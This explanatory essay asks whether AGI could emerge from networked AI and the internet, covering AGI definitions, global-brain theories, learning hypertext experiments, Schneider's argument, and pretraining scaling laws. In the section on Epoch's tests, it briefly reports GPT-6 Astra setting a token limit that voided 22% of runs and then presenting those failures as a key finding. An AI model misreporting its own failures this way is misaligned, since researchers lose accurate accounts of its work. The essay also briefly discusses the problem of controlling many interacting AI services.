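# Could artificial general intelligence emerge from joining AI to the internet's computers and data?

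## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do any intellectual task people routinely do. Some computer scientists and philosophers claim that it could arise from joining AI to the internet's computers and data, without anyone building it as a single machine.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that the usual AI safety methods suit an AGI that one institution develops as a single system. Its developers can test its abilities and add safeguards before release. A network that many companies and users assembled piece by piece would have no single owner who could do this, and there might be no date on which anyone could say it had become generally intelligent.

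The internet could contribute to artificial general intelligence in several technically different ways. It supplies most of the text on which developers train language models. It links computers in different places, which could pool their processing power to train one model. It holds pages and databases that a finished model can look up while it works on a question. It carries messages, so many AI programs can divide up a job and share results. It also connects people, who are parts of the thinking system in the broadest version of the claim. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) counts even users with handheld devices as possible "nodes". Evidence for one route is not evidence for the others. Better search results, for instance, would not show whether AI programs cooperate well.

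### Models, training and agents

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

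In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in very large amounts of text. An algorithm measures how wrong each prediction was, called the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered it. For a single token the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "The capital of Peru is Lima" and the model gave "Lima" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3, while a probability of 0.9 would give a loss of 0.1. The model learns some geography without being explicitly taught it, because knowing geography lowers the loss.

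Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This trains the model to achieve results, such as code that passes its tests, rather than to imitate text as in pretraining. Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed, so conversations with the model do not change them.

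An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using tools to pursue a given goal. Ordinary software called a scaffold gives the model the goal and carries out the actions it asks for, such as a web search, a command or an email. The scaffold then adds the results to the text the model reads next and calls the model again, repeating this until the job ends. It can also save notes to files, and an agent that works for days depends heavily on them.

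### What counts as AGI

Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a general-purpose system "capable of performing any task that humans can routinely perform". Taken literally, that includes physical tasks such as loading a washing machine. They relax the definition for networks of AI agents. A group that set the objectives and coordinated the work itself, but hired people for narrow or physical jobs, would still count as AGI in what they call a weaker sense.

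Schneider uses "strict AGI" to mean a system whose behaviour matches the cognitive capabilities of a normal human. Today's chatbots don't qualify, because they make up facts and flatter their users in ways most adults do not, and because they can write ten pages in seconds. Schneider calls them "savant systems". To become strict AGIs, they would have to lose some abilities as well as gain others, and no company has a reason to make its product less capable just to meet a definition. AI could therefore go from less capable than humans to more capable without ever being strict AGI, which makes strict AGI a poor warning sign.

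*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a measurable target for AGI: matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its scoring is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on mental tests. Ten abilities count for 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Physical skill does not count. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in reading and writing and in mathematics, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

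Averaging GPT-5's scores hides its zero in one ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead raises each score to a power p, averages the ten results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and smaller values of p give weak abilities more influence. With this formula, GPT-5's total is 57% at p = 1 and 49% at p = ½. As p approaches 0, the total falls to zero because one missing ability cancels the other nine. The argument for this method is that an extreme deficit in one area usually impairs the whole person.

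Whether Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried it before launch and described the results in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing. He set the bar at an AI as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual work one can do on a computer, and judged that the model "almost" met it. From a single prompt, it turned a tiny USB keyboard into a games console without public instructions and wrote six games for it. It also wrote an economics paper on company filing fees that was better than Mollick would expect from second-year doctoral students. The paper was 182 pages long because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut one.

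Under the literal reading of "any task", the same model falls far short. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models, including Fable 5.2, wrote code to steer a simulated humanoid robot. Fable 5.2 came second overall, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models racked only five dishes in total across 90 dishwasher trials. The models may not be the only cause of these failures. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, better control software cut the median time for a task from 16.6 minutes to 4 without changing the model.

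Fable 5.2 also fails the strict test, partly because it is too good at programming. Laundry is irrelevant to the well-educated-adult test, where the hard question is memory. A scaffold that saves notes lets an agent behave as though it remembered last week. But Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to look for the underlying ability, because a system may solve a general task through "compensatory strategies". By that standard the model still lacks memory storage, even if the model and its files together have something like it. Testing the claim about networks involves the same choice between judging one part and judging the combination.

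### What "emerge" means

In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of emergence. A phenomenon is weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern its parts, and strongly emergent when nobody could deduce those truths from the parts even in principle. One of Chalmers's examples of weak emergence is a shared computer that starts to overload at around 35 users. No programmer chose that number, but an engineer could work it out from such things as the machine's speed and memory and the way it switches between users. Chalmers sees only one clear case of strong emergence, which is consciousness. In his view, a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain could still not deduce what it is like to see red.

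The claim about AGI needs only the weak kind. A network's abilities, however startling, would follow from its models, its software and the messages that pass between them. Still, "unexpected" is a slippery standard, since it depends on who is doing the expecting, and Chalmers accepts that emergence is partly a psychological notion. The looser definition, a property of the whole that its parts lack, fits filing cabinets and decks of cards. Chalmers prefers to reserve the word for complex, interesting behaviour that comes from combining simple mechanisms in simple ways. That leaves out an ordinary business program, whose complexity a programmer put there by hand. By the same reasoning, a team of agents that follows a detailed human-written workflow is a weak example of emergence, and a crowd of agents that find each other and divide up work under a few general rules would be a much better one.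 (Machine-learning researchers also speak of "emergent abilities", meaning abilities that tests show in larger models and not in smaller ones.)

People who say that AGI might "emerge" from the internet can mean at least four things. Two of these are ability, meaning the system becomes able to do something new, and agency, meaning it pursues goals over time and chooses its own next steps. A system can easily have one without the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, observes that the well-educated-adult test leaves out autonomous agency and does not settle whether answering when prompted is enough. A model could in principle score 100% on that test and never start anything by itself, while a crude trading program can pursue one fixed goal for years.

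They may also mean consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. If Chalmers is right that physical facts do not entail facts about experience, then no record of what a network can do would settle whether it is conscious.

Finally, they may mean that a change happened and nobody noticed, which is a fact about the observers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that patchwork AGI, their term for general ability spread across a network of agents, might go unrecognised for a time. Schneider says that a global brain's hidden capacities make it hard to tell whether one already exists. Both warnings are reasonable, but neither is evidence that an AGI exists, since observers would also notice nothing if the internet contained none.

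### What single models can do in late 2026

Measuring what a network adds requires comparing it with a single model working alone, and what a single model can do has changed quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. When the model launched in September 2026, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was saying AGI had arrived. According to the software company MindStudio, the ARC Prize team, which runs ARC-AGI-3, called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but warned that a saturated benchmark does not prove general intelligence.

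Paid work is harder for agents. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. When the index began, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Fable 5, an earlier Fable model, had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger scaffolds account for some of that rise.

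In October 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, giving them 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders marked the output against the standards they apply to colleagues. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met the easier standards, so 65% doesn't mean they are two thirds of the way to automating the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Basic charts are no longer part of the test because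 Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss which findings mattered. The sample is small and comes from one employer, which also set the standard. Even so, such a large gap between models with similar benchmark scores is a good reason not to infer general ability from those scores.

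A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives similarly uneven figures from OpenAI on its own research. The company's coding agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came mostly from people, though one specialist credited an agent with important suggestions.

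### The test for each route

Tomašev and colleagues propose a criterion for recognising a patchwork AGI that also works for the other routes. They would look for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to qualify as general. This tests whether the network has an ability that its parts lack, or only more of an ability they already have.

Ten copies of a model that read ten times as many contracts in an hour are doing more work, but they haven't gained a new ability. Other cases are harder to judge because they look like new abilities but may not be. Suppose one agent can search a hospital's records, another can analyse scans, and together they reach a diagnosis that neither could reach alone. If a single agent with both permissions would have done equally well, each agent alone lacked only access. A fair comparison therefore gives the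 best single member the same tools and the same total computing power as the group.

The right baseline depends on the route. For pooled hardware, it is the model that one data centre could have trained with the same number of operations. For stored knowledge, it is the same model with the lookup switched off. For cooperating agents, it is the strongest member working alone on the full budget. When people are part of the network, there are two baselines, the people without the AI and the AI without the people. Baselines also change as models improve. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models managed software tasks of less than three hours, so a single model may now have an ability that only a group had then.

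## The idea that a computer network could become a mind

The comparison between a worldwide store of information and a brain is older than the electronic computer. *World Brain* (Wells, 1938) proposed a permanent encyclopedia that the world's universities and research institutes would contribute to and correct. Its files could be kept in more than one building, with copies in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa. Wells, a novelist who had campaigned for world government, hoped that a shared understanding of the facts would make people less inclined to go to war. Thousands of employees would sort and summarise the material, but the encyclopedia would only store knowledge, and its readers would do the thinking.

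Later writers expected more of the network itself. In a historical review, Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, sorts them by their main metaphor. Some treat the global brain as a social organism, some as a universal system of knowledge, and some as an emergent level of consciousness.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. One was that large computer networks "(and their associated users)" might "wake up", though Vinge did not explain how this would happen. Vinge would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The closest thing to evidence was Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups. Vinge thought that the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity if administrators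 could not ask the Usenet "group mind" for help. Vinge classed this kind of help, which people give each other over a network, as intelligence amplification. Amplification looked easier than building an AI because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. Vinge also described a future in which hardware becomes very powerful but nothing ever wakes up.

In the mid-1990s the AI researcher Goertzel, in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, predicted that the web as a whole would become an intelligent system, probably within years. Each page that carried a small program could act as a cluster of neurons, and each link as a synapse. No single computer came near the power of a brain, but Goertzel argued that all the computers on the web together might. A purpose-built supercomputer would go out of date too quickly. If a team spent three years wiring together 100,000 of the best chips,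 and chip speed doubled every 18 months, the finished machine would equal only 25,000 of the best chips then on sale. The web's hardware, by contrast, would improve as users replaced their computers. AI developers have since taken the approach Goertzel advised against, filling data centres with chips that become outdated within a few years.

Goertzel thought a network needed the right organisation, as well as size, to become a mind. An arbitrary crowd of programs would not produce a web mind, just as wiring together an arbitrary collection of cortical columns, which are small blocks of brain tissue, would not produce a working cortex. The organisation was to come from the psynet model, Goertzel's own theory of mind, which Goertzel said had not been definitively demonstrated empirically. In a later book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*, Goertzel also wrote that the outcome depends on whether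 engineers understand how a mind emerges from a network of computers.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts better networks and organisations as one path to superintelligence, since humanity already solves problems collectively and could improve the ways it combines minds and tools. He also considers the "more fanciful" idea that the internet might wake up. A web-based system with enormous computing power that lacked only "one crucial ingredient" might "blaze up with superintelligence" once it got that ingredient. Bostrom thought this more likely to result from years of engineering on search, software agents and the rules by which they interact than from an accident. He does not name the missing ingredient, which makes the claim hard to dispute or use.

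### A web that learns from its visitors

Heylighen, in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, complained that no earlier proposal was clear about how an intelligent network would learn, think or solve problems. He and his colleague Johan Bollen tried to explain this with a mechanism small enough to test.

Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, gave each link between two pages a number, its strength, and changed the numbers according to the paths that visitors took. They borrowed the principle from Hebb's rule in neuroscience, under which a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active at nearly the same time. They used three rules:

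- Frequency: when a visitor goes from page A to page B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- Transitivity: when a visitor goes from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- Symmetry: when a visitor goes from A to B, the link from B back to A gains 0.3.

Each page lists its links in order of strength. According to *Learning Webs*, the project's own explanation on Principia Cybernetica Web, the frequency rule alone could only strengthen existing links. The transitivity and symmetry rules add candidate links, and visitors' clicks show which of these are worth keeping.

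Suppose there are three pages, Bees, Honey and Tea, and every link starts at zero. Visitor 1 goes from Bees to Honey to Tea. The frequency rule adds 1 to each link the visitor used, the symmetry rule adds 0.3 to each reverse link, and the transitivity rule adds 0.5 to a link from Bees to Tea that no author wrote. Visitor 2 goes from Bees to Honey and leaves. Visitor 3 goes from Tea to Honey to Bees. Visitor 4 clicks on Tea in the list on the Bees page.

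| Link | After visitor 1 | After visitor 2 | After visitor 3 | After visitor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees → Honey | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Honey → Bees | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Honey → Tea | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Tea → Honey | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Bees → Tea | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tea → Bees | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

At first the Honey page lists Tea above Bees. After visitor 3, Bees ranks above Tea, 1.6 to 1.3. The shortcut from Bees to Tea triples in strength once somebody uses it. If nobody had used it, it would still have gained 0.5 whenever a visitor took the longer route, and no rule subtracts strength. Bollen and Heylighen accepted that transitivity would create some spurious links, and relied on the frequency rule to rank useful links above them.

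Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules on a network of 150 pages, each standing for one of the most common English nouns. All the links began with small random strengths. Each page showed its ten strongest links, and visitors clicked on the word they associated most closely with the title, then did the same on the next page. The researchers ran the experiment twice, using the symmetry rule only the second time, and more than 600 volunteers took part in each run over the internet. The average visitor made about ten choices.

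At the start, the list for "mind" was random: table, order, figure, party, question. After visitors had made 4,200 choices across the whole network, the list began with thought, idea, knowledge, view and education. Words also formed clusters that nobody had specified, such as time (age, century, day, evening) and control (authority, influence, power). Of the 20 strongest links in the second run, at least six had first gained strength through transitivity or symmetry, so the network's own rules had strengthened them before visitors chose them.

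The method had a weakness that Bollen and Heylighen called the attractor effect. Pages with many incoming links drew more visitors and so gained more links. In the first run, almost every path ended in the same group of abstract words, and the links of pages outside that group changed little. The symmetry rule reduced the problem by creating links back out of the group. The clusters from the two runs overlapped by 76%, but Bollen and Heylighen considered two runs too small a sample.

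In a follow-up, *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, Bollen and Heylighen replaced the volunteers with a program that chose links using a fixed table of word associations. The 20 new networks it trained closely resembled the table, with an average correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match). The test showed that the rules copy whatever associations visitors bring. It could not establish whether the table's associations were good, because Bollen and Heylighen had built the table from the networks that the volunteers trained.

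Such a network learns which pages its visitors associate with each other. It has no goals, makes no plans and never checks an answer. If the Honey page stated that wasps make honey, visitors could strengthen every link to it and no rule would detect the mistake. Bollen and Heylighen wrote that in a brain, knowledge guides behaviour, and perceiving the effects of that behaviour corrects the knowledge. They acknowledged that the web of 1996 lacked this loop because it only stored information. For real web pages they proposed "quality control", such as rewarding a link only if the visitor stayed on the page for a while. That would measure visitors' interest in a page, but not its accuracy.

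Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, described how a web with learned links might think. Their mechanism, spreading activation, first gives some pages a number, their activation, that reflects their relevance to a question. Each page passes its activation along its links in proportion to their strengths, and each receiving page adds up what it gets. In the example above, if Bees starts with an activation of 1, Honey receives 2.3/3.8, or about 0.61, and Tea receives 0.39. The pages with the highest totals are the answer.

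Heylighen and Bollen gave the example of a dog that keeps licking a mirror. A keyword search would find nothing unless somebody had written about dogs licking mirrors. Activation could spread from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching", and so reach a page about animals that like to touch glass. This would be a better search engine, but it could only find explanations already on a page. For new knowledge, they looked to data mining, in which a program might find that most mirror-licking dogs in the records have the same nervous disease and infer that the licking is a symptom. They admitted that the techniques for this were not yet integrated.

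### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

Heylighen and Bollen also expected users' brains to become nodes in the web, "stores of knowledge" that other people and the web itself could consult. The philosopher Schneider has turned a similar thought into an argument with four premises:

1. AI improves until at least one system is "hyperintelligent". The term covers superintelligences, which outdo people at everything, and also the savant systems that Schneider takes today's chatbots to be.
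2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain.
3. People become two-way nodes in that system.
4. If the first three premises hold, these "wired in" people are part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that wired-in humans become part of a global brain. Schneider believes the argument is either already sound or will be within several years.

By definition, a global brain must meet five conditions. It must be a complex adaptive system, whose interacting parts adjust to one another and to outside events without complete central control, as in an economy. It must draw on a significant amount of internet content. It must have many of the brain's capacities, such as attention, memory, prediction and face recognition. It must include nodes, which can be data centres, cameras, satellite-positioning systems or people. It must either form and pursue its own goals ("autonomous") or be under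 an organisation's control ("leashed in"). Schneider's example of a possible global brain is a future version of Google's search, mail, maps and other services, joined by increasingly capable AI.

The premise about hyperintelligence is true because of how the term is defined. A system with serious deficits counts as long as it far exceeds people in some respects, and chatbots met that standard before Schneider gave the lectures. The premise doesn't show that intelligence comes from a network, since the chatbots that satisfy it are single models trained by companies.

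The argument depends mostly on the premise that one of these systems is a global brain, which Schneider does not fully defend because it is hard to verify. Some of the conditions are easy to check. Google's services plainly use internet content and have nodes. It is much less clear how far the services form one system. Schneider suggests that integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, might offer a way to measure how tightly they affect one another, but does not attempt this. Schneider also describes a "network identification problem", in which one app can feed data to several AI systems with different owners, so even specialists may be unable to tell where a system begins and ends. Some systems may be secret, such as government networks that combine public data with surveillance. Schneider calls these "shadow megasystems" and says that outsiders cannot know how capable they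 are.

This uncertainty doesn't favour the premise, but in January 2025 Schneider predicted that it would be true within five to ten years if it wasn't already. The forecast would be more informative with a test, because the definition is so loose that Google could qualify as a "leashed in" global brain after ordinary product integration, without gaining any ability that its best model lacked.

Schneider's premise about people depends on a distinction between two kinds of node. A u-node, such as a camera filming a beach, only sends information. A d-node, or dynamical node, also receives information and responds to it. A person scrolling through social media is a d-node, because the person's behaviour changes what the ranking program shows, and what it shows changes the person's behaviour. Schneider doesn't require brain implants, or that the device become part of the user's mind. The premise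 is therefore easy to accept, but it establishes very little. The volunteers who clicked through Bollen and Heylighen's nouns were d-nodes too, since their choices reordered the lists that guided later visitors. The system they belonged to recorded only which of 150 words go together.

The last premise nearly follows from the definition, which lists human users among the possible nodes. The whole argument therefore depends on the claim that a global brain exists or soon will. Even if that claim is right, the argument would show only what people belong to. It would take a separate argument to show that the network can do things that its members and its best model cannot.

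Schneider draws a practical worry from this picture, the "megasystem control problem". Developers usually ask how to control one very capable AI, but Schneider asks who could control the combined behaviour of many AI services built by rival companies and governments, each with its own safety measures. Those measures may not work together, and no single company or government has authority over the whole. Schneider likens the usual approach to explaining how a flock moves by studying one bird. Schneider's evidence for unexpected behaviour is a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's agents began stockpiling objects to gain an advantage over the other team. OpenAI rewarded the agents for winning over a very large number of games, so the experiment shows what competition under a shared scoring system can produce. It is weaker evidence about services that merely happen to meet online.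 The control problem doesn't depend on the global brain, because simple programs with different owners can also interact in ways that none of the owners intended.

### Whether the internet could be conscious

Vinge's phrase "wake up" suggests awareness, and Goertzel compared the early internet to the mind of a very young child. Schneider doesn't claim that a global brain would have feelings, consciousness or self-awareness, and recommends a "wait and see" approach to consciousness in AI generally.

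The neuroscientist Christof Koch has taken the possibility more seriously, on the basis of Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. The theory identifies consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi), which roughly measures how far the causes and effects within a whole system exceed those of its parts taken separately. In the early 2010s Koch noted that the internet's computers had far more transistors between them than a brain has synapses, and suggested that it might feel like something to be the internet. But Φ depends on how integrated a system is, and having many parts does not guarantee integration. Computers on the internet exchange packets of data intermittently, while neurons are always connected. Koch has since argued that conventional digital chips have very little integrated information, whatever program they run.

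Under the theory's exclusion rule, when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. So if the users' brains are much more integrated than the network that joins them, the users are conscious and the network is not.

Integrated information theory is controversial, but it isn't needed to decide whether a network has reached AGI. That depends on what the network can do, which tests can measure. Proponents of the theory accept that two systems can behave identically while one has a high Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, and the other has none. A network could therefore do every intellectual task without any experience, or could be conscious and still useless. Consciousness would affect how people ought to treat the network.

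### Connection, people and objectives

Critics who leave consciousness aside can still object that connection alone doesn't make a brain. Evolution shaped the human brain's wiring over hundreds of millions of years, and learning keeps adjusting it according to what happens when a person acts. Authors and companies, by contrast, link web pages for their own reasons. In a passage about fast computers, Vinge suggests that a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years would probably not arrive at any human insight, while a cleverly rewired one might.

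One reply is that the organisation can come after the connections. Bollen and Heylighen's word network began at random and had a fairly orderly structure after 2,500 clicks. Another reply, from Schneider, is that the market rewards general intelligence, because companies profit from joining their services together and need general-purpose AI to do it. Both replies are reasonable, but the connections don't produce the organisation in either case. In the word network it came from rules the researchers chose, and in Schneider's case it would come from models that companies train.

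A system that includes people may also get its intelligence from them. The word network clearly did, because the volunteers already knew that "thought" belongs with "mind". Bollen and Heylighen answered that a specialist page's readers together know more than its author, so their combined paths can reveal links the author would have missed. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and any fluent speaker could have written down most of the associations among the network's 150 common nouns.

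On Vinge's approach, the objection is correct but doesn't matter. If people and computers together form something more capable than either, the result is important whichever part supplies the thinking. A company can build an airliner that no employee could build alone, and Bostrom's collective intelligence includes such organisations. But this reply changes the claim, because most definitions describe AGI as an AI system. If a network's general ability disappears when the people log off, the network is a new way of organising people, much as Wells imagined.

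The strongest objection to the original idea is that the internet has no shared objective. Pretraining improves a language model by reducing its loss, a measure of its prediction error, but nobody can compute an equivalent measure for the internet. Its companies pursue revenue, its users pursue their own interests, and no process corrects the whole network after a bad result. Heylighen and Bollen recognised a version of this problem. They argued that knowledge is easy to share, since a fact loses none of its value when more people know it, but that a "super-organism" would also have to merge its members' conflicting goals and values. They saw huge obstacles to this and declined to predict the outcome.

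Schneider's analogy with economies is a partial answer. Prices coordinate millions of people who have no common goal, so order can arise without one. But in an economy, people solve the problems. Another answer is to add the missing goals deliberately. IEET's *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013), a think-tank post that reprints a summary from the Global Brain Institute, outlines an AGI that would study the internet and serve as the global brain's "central conscious theater", giving that brain more unified and goal-directed thinking. Engineers would have to build this AGI first, so it would not emerge from the network.

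The internet can also supply a training signal without having a goal of its own. Heylighen and Bollen hoped that millions of people adding knowledge to the web would solve one of AI's oldest problems, how to supply the enormous number of common-sense facts that intelligent behaviour requires. They expected the web's links to organise that knowledge, but the text itself turned out to be more useful, as material for pretraining. Developers pretrain models inside data centres on copies of web pages, and the connections between the internet's computers play no part in the learning.

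## What training on the web's text produces

Developers get web pages from crawlers, programs that download a page, follow its links and download the pages they lead to. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes free snapshots of a few billion pages each, and large AI companies also run their own crawlers. Raw snapshots are poor training material because much of the text is menus, cookie notices, spam and the same articles copied across hundreds of sites.

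Filtering removes most of this. The company Hugging Face documented the steps in 2024, when it released a public training set called FineWeb. Starting from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, it extracted the main text of each page, dropped pages that simple rules flagged as junk (for too many repeated lines, for example), kept the English ones and deleted near-duplicates. About 15 trillion tokens remained. For a stricter version, Hugging Face had a language model grade roughly half a million pages for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, and used it to filter the full set down to 1.3 trillion tokens. Models trained on this smaller set did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the full one.

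Better text has probably mattered more than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them. At the largest scale they tried, 10^19 arithmetic operations, newer datasets cut the computing needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Companies use millions of times more computing to train their main models, and the tests were easy, so the relative gains may be different at full size.

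### Why predicting text takes knowledge

Knowing that Lima is the capital of Peru helps a model predict a few sentences. Predicting other text well requires a calculation. Suppose a bank statement lists an opening balance of 340, a deposit of 85, a withdrawal of 120 and a closing balance. A model that has learned only what bank statements look like can expect a three-digit number, but it must spread its probability over about 900 of them. If the number is a single token, its loss is ln(900), or about 6.8. A model that can add and subtract will give 305 a probability close to 1, for a loss close to 0.

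So the training algorithm favours parameters that do sums, although nobody designed it to teach arithmetic. The pressure is weak. If one token in 100,000 depends on a sum like this, learning to do such sums perfectly lowers the average loss by less than 0.0001. Models therefore tend to learn common patterns before rare skills, and a tiny fall in average loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

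OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team thought of pretraining as compression, according to *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking training runs. A computer can store a token in about −log₂(p) bits if a model gave that token probability p, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads 1.4 trillion tokens has one parameter for every 20 tokens, so it cannot memorise most of what it reads and does better by learning rules that cover many cases.

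Learning to predict web text also produces unwanted behavior. If most pages misquote a famous line, a model minimizes its loss by predicting the misquotation. Writers usually publish a conclusion without their working, so the model has to produce in one step an answer that a person might have needed a page of notes to reach. Models avoid this by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning.

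### How loss falls with size and data

Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data. The researchers trained more than 400 models and found that the best-fitting constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

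For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, limited size adds 0.083 to the loss and limited data adds 0.163, bringing it to about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so increasing both tenfold takes 100 times as many operations.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
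|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10^27 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the next by only 0.06.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in work for OpenAI, advised developers to use most of any extra computing for larger models. DeepMind's Gopher followed that pattern, with 280 billion parameters trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, worse than that of the 70-billion-parameter model trained with a similar number of operations. DeepMind built the smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

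Developers use such laws to plan. A team trains a series of small models, fits a curve and then, in the words of the online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws*, will "bet a year of cluster time on its extrapolation". The extrapolation is less certain than the formula makes it look. The largest of the 400 models had about 16 billion parameters, so every row of the table above lies outside the fitted range. Researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the paper's charts in 2024, found that the published constants fitted it badly, and put the floor at about 1.82. With their constants, the first two rows come to 1.97 and 1.89. Any such constants apply only to one training recipe and one mixture of text, so better filtering or a better model design changes them. The formula also doesn't link a loss of 1.81 to any particular ability.

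### The acceleration of 2026

The scaling law predicts that each hundredfold increase in scale brings half as much improvement as the last, which makes it easy to believe that pretraining is finished, and in late 2024 many people did. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected press reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had been disappointed by their latest large training runs. OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4 had reportedly improved on it by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned lawmakers that their rules assumed a method that might be "hitting a wall". GPT-4.5 was poorly received when it came out in February 2025, and GPT-5, released later that year, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

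Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described the slowdown as a pause, because companies had run short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve a model than a larger pretraining run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 processors at the start of 2025. A run 100 times larger than GPT-4's would have used around half of them for three months.

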